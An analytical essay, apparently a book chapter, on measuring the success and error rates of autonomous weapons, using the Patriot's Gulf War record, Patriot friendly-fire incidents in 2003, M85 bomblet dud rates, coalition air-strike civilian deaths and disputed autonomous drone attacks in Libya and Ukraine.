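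A supervisor's approval is evidence that a target is real only if the supervisor rejects a larger share of wrong flags than of right ones. For the recogniser that flagged 19 real targets and about 20 other vehicles, a supervisor who rejects 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones leaves about 17 real targets and four other vehicles, so about 81% of the attacks are right. If the supervisor rejects only 20% of the wrong flags and still 10% of the right ones, about 16 other vehicles remain and only 52% of the attacks are right. A supervisor who rejects flags at random prevents some wrong attacks but also stops the same share of right ones.

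In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that speed and machine-filtered information leave a supervisor much less to contribute. People working with computers tend to reason quickly and automatically, so they overlook reasons for doubt and gaps in the evidence. Training could help, but frequent software updates make it hard for operators to learn how a system behaves and when it fails.

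The operator's judgement also depends on what information the machine selects and how it presents it. Schwarz mentions a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Someone who sees only the label "wolf" and a high score can't tell that the animal hardly affected the result. Similarly, a supervisor who sees a cropped image and "armoured vehicle, 0.87" may confirm a wrong label because the image that caused the error also misleads the supervisor.

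Software that filters targets can hide the alternatives from a commander, who may then not realise that there was a choice. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts this with ordinary automation bias, in which the commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. A supervisor who sees only flagged vehicles can prevent false engagements but can't discover the tanks that the recogniser missed.

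Careful checking is harder still when flags arrive quickly. Suppose each drone flags an object every five minutes and a proper check takes 40 seconds. One supervisor can then keep up with seven drones. With 20 drones, a new flag arrives every 15 seconds, so the supervisor must rush the checks, let flags accumulate or approve some unchecked. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn raised this worry about people who supervise several systems, saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

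The Israeli experiments found the opposite of Schwarz's claim that the imbalance between people and AI invariably skews outcomes towards the machine's decision. Her argument about information still holds, because a person who distrusts a machine may have no good way to tell its correct recommendations from its mistakes.

Her argument is strongest for an attack that lasts seconds, with one camera and a supervisor who sees only the software's summary. It is weaker if the drone can circle while the supervisor looks at a second drone's video or calls a patrol that can see the road. The patrol may know that the truck is carrying evacuees, which software could not work out from the drone's own image. Armies can preserve the supervisor's advantage over the software by limiting how many drones one person supervises and by showing that person the whole scene as well as the flagged object.

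An army could also measure how well crews catch false flags by inserting known ones into exercises, at the low rate that crews would meet in combat, and counting how many false and correct flags each crew rejects. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. If a crew rejects false and correct flags at the same rate, its approval provides no additional evidence that the target is correct. The result would apply only while the link works. Once jamming cuts it, a patrol that sees evacuees climb into the truck can still warn the supervisor, but the supervisor can no longer stop the drone.

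## What combat records show about success and error rates

If an army tries to find out what a weapon hit after each mission, it can eventually estimate the weapon's success rate in real fighting, against an enemy who hides and jams, which no trial can offer. But that rate depends on a count of attacks, a definition of success and evidence of what happened to each target, and armies at war rarely have good versions of all three. In March 1991, after the Gulf War had ended, the US Army put the success rate of its Patriot missile in that war at 96%. In April 1992 it lowered the figure to 59%.

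### How failures drop out of a record

Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, of which 60 reach the target area and 30 hit their target. The success rate is 30% per launch or 50% per drone that arrived, but the 50% figure leaves out the 40 drones that crashed or lost their way. The definition of success can change the figure just as much. A drone may hit a tank and cause only minor damage, so the hit rate will be higher than the rate of tanks destroyed.

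Evidence about what happened to the targets is usually the weakest part of a combat record, because the weapon destroys its own camera, the enemy holds the ground where it came down, and the people counting often want a high number. If a unit can confirm 30 hits and 10 failures from 100 attacks and knows nothing about the other 60, the true success rate could be anything from 30% to 90%. The unit would get 75% if it left out the unknown cases, and 90% if it counted every attack as a success unless somebody proved otherwise.

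If an army counts every attack as a success unless somebody detects a failure, its recorded failure rate is f × d, where f is the share of attacks that fail and d is the share of failures detected. If 20% of attacks fail and the army detects one failure in ten, it records a failure rate of 2%. The army probably detects a smaller share of attacks on the wrong target than of misses. A tank that a drone missed may keep firing at the soldiers who launched the drone, but the neighbours of a family killed behind enemy lines seldom have any way to tell the army.

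### The Patriot's shrinking success rate

The Patriot is an anti-aircraft system that the US Army adapted in the 1980s to shoot down short-range ballistic missiles. In 1991 it defended Israel and Saudi Arabia against Iraq's Scud missiles. Like an attack drone, the interceptor destroys itself, and the system could also work without human approval. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) explains that the batteries in Israel ran in automatic mode until 26 January, when crews switched to semiautomatic so that the system would aim only at the fastest falling object.

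Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, put the number of Scuds that Patriots engaged at about 44, with 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. "Engaged" means that a battery launched at least one Patriot at the Scud, whatever came of it. During the war, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold*, the American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, claimed 33 successes out of 33. President Bush told workers at the factory of Raytheon, the manufacturer, that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42, as The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* recalls. The official figure then fell in steps:

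| Date | Official claim |
|---|---|
| 15 February 1991 | 98% (41 of 42) |
| March 1991 | 96% |
| May 1991 | 69% |
| April 1992 | 59% |
| April 1992, warheads destroyed with "high confidence" | 25% |

The 59% combines 70% in Saudi Arabia with 40% in Israel, or about 26 of the 44 Scuds.

Testing had not prepared Patriot crews for the Scuds that Iraq fired. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth 1992), a study for Congress, reports the Army's statement that its engineering tests against missile targets had been completely successful. But the commander of the US Patriot forces in Israel told Congress that his soldiers had trained for a fastball and faced a knuckleball. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to increase their range, and they tended to break up on the way down, so the warhead fell among pieces of its own missile.

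### No damage found

The Army scored an engagement as a "warhead kill" if the Patriot made the Scud's warhead explode or burn in the air, or turned it into a dud. A "mission kill" meant the Patriot had pushed the Scud off course, with no significant damage in the defended area. "No kill" required a large explosion on the ground that caused significant damage. Hildreth objected that these categories did not allow for uncertainty, and the Army's revised study listed only two outcomes as unknown.

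For most of the warhead kills claimed for Patriot in the Gulf War, a critical part of the evidence was that nobody had reported damage on the ground. A lack of reports is reasonable evidence in the middle of Tel Aviv, but not in a desert where nobody looked. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992) describes the Army's main damage survey in Saudi Arabia. The survey covered about a third of the engagements there and relied on one engineer, who worked for 24 days in February and March. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, often after the crater had been filled in.

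Suppose Patriots destroyed only 9% of the Scuds, so that the true failure rate f was 91%. If searchers found damage after 45% of those failures (d), the recorded failure rate f × d would be 41% and the recorded success rate 59%, which is the Army's figure. The Army also had other evidence, so this calculation doesn't reconstruct its method, but it shows that a missile that hardly ever worked could have received the same score. Searchers could easily have missed the other 55% of failures, since Lewis and Postol note that fewer than one Scud in four reportedly caused casualties or significant damage, mainly because Scuds were so inaccurate.

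According to a statement by the committee's chairman, the Army also scored a dud as a warhead kill if a Patriot had tried to intercept it, even though investigators found Scuds with concrete warheads or broken fuse wires. Scuds that no Patriot engaged serve as a control group, and some of them also broke up and failed to explode. One warhead landed intact in a building in Tel Aviv on 19 January, before any Patriot was operating in Israel.

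### What the crews and computers recorded

Patriot units did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because the Army feared that recorders would cause malfunctions. Lewis and Postol counted only three of about 47 engagements in which recorders ran. Without a recorder, a crew member had to press a button during the attack to print the radar data. Hildreth found such printouts for only about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, and they showed that a Patriot had detonated on its target in only one case.

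The Patriot computer displayed a "probable kill" when an interceptor detonated at the time and place the computer had calculated. But the fuse could detonate the interceptor at up to six times the distance at which it could destroy a Scud, and the computer would still record a kill. A drone that transmits "target struck" just before impact would create the same problem, because the message reports a predicted hit.

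The Army filled the gaps with people's accounts. One of its main sources was a spreadsheet that an office in Texas had compiled partly from telephone calls to units. Some units reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The manager responsible said he had never meant the spreadsheet to be an analysis. Hildreth gives an earlier example of unreliable memory, from 1988, when the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. One operator pressed the wrong button 23 times and reported that he had pressed the right one a few times. The ship's radar tapes revealed the error, but there were no tapes of most Patriot engagements.

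### What 9% and 16% are percentages of

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the engagements in which the Army was highly confident that a warhead had been destroyed. A summary of GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reports strong evidence of success in about 9% of cases and weaker evidence in another 16%. The summary is inconsistent about the 9%, describing it in one place as a share of Patriot launches and in another as a share of the engagements that the Army believed were warhead kills.

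Neither can be right, because the Army fired 158 Patriots, and 9% of those would be 14 kills, more than the 11 or so that the Army claimed with high confidence. According to Sullivan and colleagues, those 11 cases were 25% of the 44 Scuds that Patriots engaged. Strong evidence supported about four of them, which is 9% of 44, and the other seven make up the 16%. Strong evidence included a recovered warhead with holes or Patriot fragments in it, or radar data that showed debris in the air after a Patriot detonated. In the seven weaker cases, radar data might show that a Patriot had come close to the Scud, but not that it had damaged it.

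The 9% figure is the share of engagements with strong evidence of success, not an estimate of the success rate, because a Patriot could have destroyed a warhead over empty desert and left no evidence. Hildreth also found only one claimed kill with credible data at every step from launch to ground damage, but he wrote that he was assessing the Army's evidence rather than the missile.

Israel had better evidence because its teams inspected the impact sites, mostly in a city, soon after each attack. Moshe Arens, the wartime defence minister, later said there was no evidence of more than one successful intercept over Israel, and The Independent quotes him as calling the Patriot's effectiveness "minuscule and, in fact, meaningless". One success in 16 is about 6%, whereas the Army claimed 40% in Israel. The Army's own figures were lower for Israel than for Saudi Arabia, as we should expect if closer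 searches find more failures, although crews in the two countries also operated the system somewhat differently.

The people who scored the engagements had an interest in the result. They came from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices, and Raytheon supported them under a contract for which the Army had paid $520,000 by April 1992. This doesn't show that anyone cheated, and the Army did lower its own figures. But the Army produced its revised analysis only after congressional investigators began asking questions.

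### The launches that the success rate left out

A success rate per Scud also leaves out the missiles that flew at something other than a Scud. According to the committee, at least 45% of the 158 Patriots flew at debris or false targets. Lewis and Postol cite a press report that about 47 flew at debris and about 24 flew into empty sky because of electronic noise from American equipment.

For a drone, these would count as false engagements, and a rate of nearly one in two would end most programmes. Over a desert they mostly just waste missiles, but some Patriots dived into the ground, and one probably injured people and damaged buildings in Riyadh. In testimony from April 1992, GAO criticised the Army's earlier assessment because it considered only the damage from Scud warheads, left out the false targets and did not account for all the missiles fired.

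### The dispute over the videos

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague George Lewis used television footage of many of the engagements to check the Army's claims. They measured the distance between each Patriot's fireball and the Scud when the fireball first appeared on screen.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified to the committee, argued that the cameras were too slow to show reliably whether a Patriot had hit. They took 30 frames a second, and a Scud high in the atmosphere moved about 70 metres between frames. A Patriot that detonated right in front of a warhead would therefore often appear behind it in the next frame, so a hit would look like a miss.

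He was right about the cameras, but Lewis and Postol had allowed for the delay. They called an attempt a clear miss only if the fireball was at least as far from the warhead as the Scud travelled in three frames. The delay can account for at most one frame's travel, so the Patriot must have missed by at least two, or about 140 metres at that height. Its fragments were lethal only within 5 to 10 metres. Viewing the scene at an angle shortens both the miss distance and the Scud's movement on screen by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

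Of 32 attempts, 24 were clear misses by this rule. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so Lewis and Postol relied on other evidence, such as whether a bright object came out on nearly the same path and whether a flash followed on the ground. After adding tapes that showed only part of an engagement, they scored 29 engagements and found 28 failures, one case that may have been outside the defended area, and no destroyed warhead.

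GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) agreed with the critics. Experts had told GAO staff that the tapes did not show depth, that miss distance could not be measured from one camera, and that broadcasters might have spliced different engagements together. GAO did not do its own technical analysis of the tapes. *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, a later rebuttal, claimed that Lewis and Postol's criteria for success "virtually guarantee" a verdict of failure.

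Sullivan and colleagues rejected most of the main technical objections. A picture too blurry to distinguish a 5-metre miss from a 15-metre one can still show a miss of 140 metres. Zimmerman had also suggested that the ground flashes might be burning fuel or the impact of a dud, but extensive damage accompanied six of the 18 flashes, and the one known dud on tape produced no flash. Sullivan and colleagues did not measure the tapes themselves, so their review supports the method but not the individual scores.

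The two sets of scores cannot both be right. The Army's 59% implies 18 failures among 44 Scuds, but Lewis and Postol counted at least 26 separate failures in the filmed engagements alone. If their count is right, Patriots succeeded against at most 18 of the 44 Scuds, or 41%, even if they stopped every unfilmed Scud. The Army's scores for individual Scuds would show where the two counts differ, but nobody has published them.

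Patriot's record was unusual mainly because outsiders examined it so closely. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon about how the F-117 bomber, the Tomahawk missile and laser-guided bombs performed in the same war were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

### A weapon that leaves its failures on the ground

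The M85 is an Israeli bomblet that artillery shells scatter over a target, typically 49 to a shell. It should explode on impact, and in one version a back-up fuse should destroy any bomblet that doesn't. Its failure rate was advertised at about 1%. A failed bomblet, unlike a drone that vanishes, stays where it fell, so people can count the failures afterwards.

Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006. Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears mines, then studied individual strike sites with weapons specialists. They used the remains of the shells to estimate how many bomblets had fallen at each site, and compared this with the number of unexploded ones that clearance teams had found. For example, if a site had the remains of ten shells that each carried 49 bomblets, 490 had fallen, and 49 duds would mean a failure rate of 10%. In 2007 they concluded that about a tenth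 of the bomblets with the back-up fuse had failed.

Surveyors who overlook a shell will underestimate the number of bomblets and so overestimate the dud rate. Their estimate will be too low if duds sank into mud or villagers carried them away. Neither error seems likely to account for a tenfold difference.

Defenders of such bomblets often count only "hazardous" duds, which are armed and may explode at a touch, and exclude those that never armed. This measure of success is a poor one for a farmer, because unarmed bomblets still contain explosive and he can't tell which kind he has found. Armies that owned the M85, including Britain's, had also relied on their own trials, in which it failed much less often than in Lebanon. Those trials may well have been honest, but bomblets are more likely to explode when they land on a hard, flat range than when they land in soft soil or catch in an olive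 tree. More trials on the same range would have made the estimated failure rate more precise without making it accurate for conditions like those in Lebanon.

### Civilian deaths that nobody counted

In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated the American-led coalition's air strikes against the Islamic State in Iraq for the New York Times Magazine. They visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes, interviewed survivors and witnesses, looked for bomb fragments and compared satellite images. They also took the coordinates of 103 strikes in three areas to the coalition's analysts.

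About one in five of the sampled coalition strikes had killed civilians. By the coalition's count, 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had done so, or about one in 157. The rate in the sample was 31 times the coalition's. If it held for the whole campaign, the coalition had recognised only about 3% of the strikes that killed civilians.

The sample came from populated areas, while the coalition's total included strikes on open country, so part of the gap may reflect where the bombs fell. Witnesses can also be wrong about whether a neighbour was a fighter. But the coalition usually judged reports of deaths without visiting the site or speaking to survivors. It relied on its own logs and aerial video, which doesn't show people inside buildings.

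Some of the strikes that killed civilians may not have been false engagements, but Khan and Gopal found no sign of an Islamic State target near about half of them. In one of these, in 2015, aircraft bombed Basim Razzo's house outside Mosul and killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted the video online and described the strike as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. The strike would count as a success by any measure of accuracy, because the bombs landed where people aimed them.

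In these operations, people chose the targets and watched the results. An army using a drone that is out of contact has even less information about what the drone hit, so its detection rate (d) for false engagements may be lower than 3%.

### Claims from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has involved far more drone attacks than any earlier war, and many of them were filmed, often by a second drone. The footage is a poor basis for estimating success or error rates because the Ukrainian government gives units points for hits they can prove on video, which they exchange for equipment. Units therefore have an incentive to document hits well, but they earn no points for documenting misses or attacks on the wrong person.

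In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. "Autonomous" here mainly meant terminal guidance, so a person had still chosen the target. These round ranges look more like estimates from people in the field than counts, and they do not include a rate of false engagements.

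The improvement is plausible because jamming is worst near the target, where the software takes over. Its measured size depends on whether hits are counted per launch or per attack the software begins. Suppose that of 100 drones with terminal guidance, 40 crash or lose their link before the pilot can mark a target, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The hit rate is then 75% per attack but only 45% per launch. Comparing the 75% with the per-launch rate of ordinary drones would make the software look much better than it is.

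Jakub Jajcay, a volunteer who flew drones for Ukraine, published figures from his own unit in June 2025. About 43% of its sorties hit the intended target, with the target correctly identified and the warhead working. When he included missions that commanders requested but the unit had to turn down, the success rate fell to between 20% and 30%. These figures cover only one unit, but Jajcay stated what he counted as a success and which missions he included, which most claims don't. His unit's 43% is at least twice the 10–20% that Bondar gives for drones without autonomous navigation, so a large part of any reported improvement may depend on which pilots the software is compared with. Jajcay's figures don't show how often drones struck the wrong target, because such a strike would be counted with all the other failures.

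Auterion, the company whose quadcopters hit a tank with chalk in Maryland, has made the largest claim. Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg in 2026 that drones with its support had carried out about 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, according to RTVI. He said drones with automatic target recognition had made hundreds of strikes. That is at most about one in six, so in most of the 6,000 strikes "autonomous" probably meant that the software followed a target a person had marked. Meier says a person must still confirm each target the software selects. If that happened in the strikes with automatic target recognition, they were not attacks by lethal autonomous systems either.

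Auterion counted the 6,000 strikes itself, and a success rate can't be calculated without the number of launches. That count would mean that 80% of the drones made a strike if Auterion's customers launched 7,500, but only 20% if they launched 30,000. It is also unclear whether a "strike" means that the drone hit its target or only that it attacked. RTVI's account has no figure for false engagements.

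Even a claim of no false engagements would be weak evidence that none had occurred. Suppose that 0.5% of the 6,000 strikes, or 30, hit the wrong person or object. If each error had a 3% chance of being recorded, as the comparison in Iraq suggests, there would be about a 40% chance that none of the 30 had been recorded.

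## What investigations of single failures show

A success rate measures how often a weapon fails, but not why. Investigators who study a single failure can often find its cause and sometimes a repair, but they can't tell from one case how common that cause is. Suppose they recover a crashed drone and prove that ice on the lens made its recogniser fail. They still wouldn't know whether ice causes one crash in a hundred or most of them, or whether other drones have hit the right target with ice on the lens.

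### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. British investigators had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from American and British witnesses, which is far more evidence than anyone usually has after a drone strike.

The Patriot's computer classifies objects on its radar partly by how they fly and partly by whether they answer a friend-or-foe signal. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), explains that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad. They covered many such missiles from around the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have. As the Tornado began its descent,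 it met these criteria, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them.

The friend-or-foe check should have caught the mistake. A battery sends a coded signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer. Ground crew had tested the equipment's encrypted mode before the engines started and found it working. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any signal during the whole mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that didn't trigger a cockpit warning.

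The battery couldn't check a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, because it didn't have the codes loaded. If the power failure disabled both modes, loading the codes would not have saved this Tornado, though it might have saved an aircraft with a different fault.

The Patriot crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the air traffic. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery worked on its own. According to FlightGlobal, the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks and had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before.

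The British board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but the difference matters because the crew could have made a radio call in a minute but hardly in ten seconds. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

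The board listed eight contributory factors, including the missile description, the firing rules, the crew's training and a return route planned without regard to the Patriots' positions. US Central Command, which ran its own investigation, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's equipment. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). These findings are compatible, because a change to any of several factors might have saved the aircraft. Which one an investigator calls "the cause" depends partly on what the investigator thinks people could have changed.

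### The Hornet

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet over central Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts of the incident conflict.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of how the jet was shot down. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also labelled its track as a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how so many people mistook a jet for a much faster missile. The agreement between the batteries was probably weaker evidence than it seemed, since batteries with the same kind of radar and software can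 make the same mistake.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of human factors in the two shootdowns. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a different sequence of events. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders put launchers on standby so that someone could double-check before a Patriot fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found the Hornet while searching for the ballistic missile.

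The two versions call for different repairs. If the operators misread a real jet, the Army needed better classification and friend-or-foe checks. If the missile track was false, the Army needed to deal with the interference and change a control that could fire a missile when an officer only meant to get ready. Hawley's account explains more, but he published it fourteen years later, and it includes his belief about what the launch crew knew. A reporter who travelled with a Patriot unit gives his account some support. In an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, the reporter describes operators seeing false targets that the system identified as incoming ballistic missiles. Radar recordings could show whether the missile track began at the Hornet's position.

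### What the Defense Science Board and the Army study concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns and a third incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. It warned that there is often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure", but it identified several weaknesses. The encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries received too little information from other radars and command posts. The Patriot ran largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust it. This design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the Patriots engaged nine missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

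In the Army's own study, Hawley found that operational tests before the war had already shown that the Patriot misclassified aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not include warnings about it. After the Patriot's apparent success in 1991, which outsiders later disputed, its units came to value "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key posts. Hawley's team recommended that the Army rethink the operators' role and develop more expert crews.

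Hawley worked backwards from two failures to this explanation. The nine successful engagements took place in the same organisation, with the same emphasis on trusting the computer, and each time crews were right to trust it. The study therefore can't show how many more Iraqi missiles would have got through if crews had hesitated more. Hawley also had a view to defend, having warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992.

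His explanation is more convincing because the misclassifications had appeared in tests before the war, and a test of revised software after the war again produced simulated attacks on friendly aircraft. A problem that recurs with other crews and other software is unlikely to result from a rare combination of events. Investigators could not have established this from the two shootdowns alone.

### Two engagements out of eleven

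Hawley's study gives the Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 as 18% of engagements. American units made 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Shooting down one fewer friendly aircraft would have made the rate 10% (1/10), and one more would have made it 25% (3/12). If the 11 engagements were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 2% to 52%.

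The rules for firing Patriot missiles changed during the campaign, so these incidents are not a random sample of one unchanging system. Commanders changed the launch procedure after the loss of the Tornado. After the loss of the Hornet, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence, and the units launched no more missiles in that campaign.

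The 18% is the share of engagements that were mistakes, not the chance that a Patriot would attack a passing friendly aircraft. There were two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,500. The Defense Science Board pointed out that about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could lead to a shootdown.

The friendly-fire share also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriots had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been about 2% of engagements. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a military spokesperson who said that Patriots did not fire at six other Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. If the crews had engaged those six as well as the nine, the share would have been 12%, although the danger to friendly aircraft would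 have been the same.

Suppose a drone that hunts tanks among civilian traffic destroys a bus. Investigating that one attack can't establish what share of the drone's attacks are mistaken, which a commander would use to judge how far to trust each attack. Nor can it establish the risk per journey, which would matter more to a bus driver in the search area.

Until investigators establish what happened, it may be unclear which weapon to count the failure against. In early March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s by mistake. Days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that most people suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, while anonymous sources had told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was to blame.

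### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery assigned to defend the air base there failed to track the missile and never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the computer handled time.

The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment somebody switched it on, and converted this count into seconds to predict where a target would appear next. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. It therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second with every tick. The radar then looked for the target in slightly the wrong place, and the shift grew for as long as the computer kept running:

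| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in where the radar looked (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The radar processed only a limited window around the predicted position. After about 20 hours, the window had shifted so far that the target lay outside it. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

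The Army had designed the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place, so a test based on its intended use would have missed the fault. If the system had tracked every target in 1,000 eight-hour tests, those results would have ruled out a failure rate above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, by the trial-number formula. But a battery that had run for 100 hours would still have lost every Scud. A single 21-hour test would have revealed more about this fault than all 1,000 shorter tests.

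The same kind of fault could affect a drone that flies for forty minutes, if soldiers leave its computer switched on in a launch container for three days beforehand. Testers would have to cover the waiting time as well as the flight.

Investigators could also generalise from the single failure at Dhahran. The error followed from the code, and GAO checked the calculation, so the same fault would affect any battery that ran that software for long enough. To find out how many other Scuds got through for this reason, they would have needed to know how long each battery had been running.

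On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the window shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. American officials assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned units about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. GAO mentions an endurance test only among the steps the Army took afterwards.

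### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Investigators of the Patriot failures could question crews and study the software. Outsiders have had no such access in several widely cited cases of autonomous attack, and later accounts of those cases go beyond the original evidence.

In 2020, forces of Libya's Government of National Accord drove back the army of Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that dives at its target, as an example of the autonomous systems. It described these systems as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operator.

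The word "or" leaves open whether remotely piloted aircraft carried out some or all of these attacks. The remark about connectivity describes what the weapons could do without a link, so someone may still have been controlling a Kargu-2 during any particular attack. People can also fly the Kargu-2 manually, as The Verge noted in an article excerpted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook.

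The Verge also read the panel's phrase "significant casualties" as referring to Haftar's troops. The phrase follows a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems, and the sentence then describes how their operators used them to avoid jamming. It therefore more plausibly refers to losses of Pantsirs, although "casualties" is an odd word for equipment.

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that an autonomous drone had attacked soldiers, but qualified this with "if confirmed" and noted that it was unclear whether anyone had died. Military Africa (2021) omitted these caveats and claimed that the drone killed a human target without being instructed to do so. An account on the Hungarian website Corvinak goes much further, claiming that a Kargu-2 malfunctioned in March 2020, found targets in a populated area and caused civilian casualties.

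Corvinak gives no source for the malfunction or the civilian deaths it reports, and the panel's description of the attacks mentions neither. Corvinak also says that Haftar's army used the drone, but names Haftar's own soldiers as the intended targets. The panel attributes the drones to Haftar's opponents. The Kargu-2 may well have attacked people autonomously in Libya, but nobody can count a success, a miss or a false engagement without an identified attack and a known target.

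### Recovered V2U drones

Wreckage can provide firmer evidence. McAuliffe reports that Ukrainian analysts who examined recovered Russian V2U drones found an Nvidia computer running AI software. The late-2025 versions had no radio. If that holds for several intact drones, it is strong evidence that nobody could approve or cancel an attack after launch.

The hardware is weaker evidence about how the drones selected their targets. A camera and a fast processor would suit both a drone that searches for anything resembling a truck and one that compares the ground with stored images and dives at a building somebody chose before launch. Analysts would need the software and the mission settings to tell the two apart. McAuliffe raises a similar doubt about Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, which had a reputation for autonomy but may have followed a pre-programmed plan.

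If a drone's memory survives, analysts could run its recogniser on their own test images and measure how often it labels a bus as a military vehicle. They still would not know what another V2U's camera captured before the drone exploded. Drones that work as intended destroy themselves, so those recovered intact have mostly failed in some way. A high share of faults among them would not mean that faults were as common across the whole fleet.

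### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026 an AI-guided Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. McAuliffe writes that people chose the general target area and software chose the final strike point, which she calls partial autonomy. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) claims that the drone "independently selected" the petrol station. McAuliffe's more limited account deserves more weight because the OECD page is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor. The OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view.

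Even her account doesn't settle the main question, which is whether people or software selected the petrol station. If the "general target area" was a whole district, the software selected the station, and this was an attack by a lethal autonomous system. If the area was the station itself, people selected the target and the software only decided where on the site to strike.

The deaths also do not show that the software made a mistake. It may have mistaken a fuel tanker for a military vehicle, or it may have struck the kind of place it was set to attack. Both accounts support the location, the three deaths and some use of AI guidance, but not the claim that the software misidentified its target.

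### The records an investigator would need

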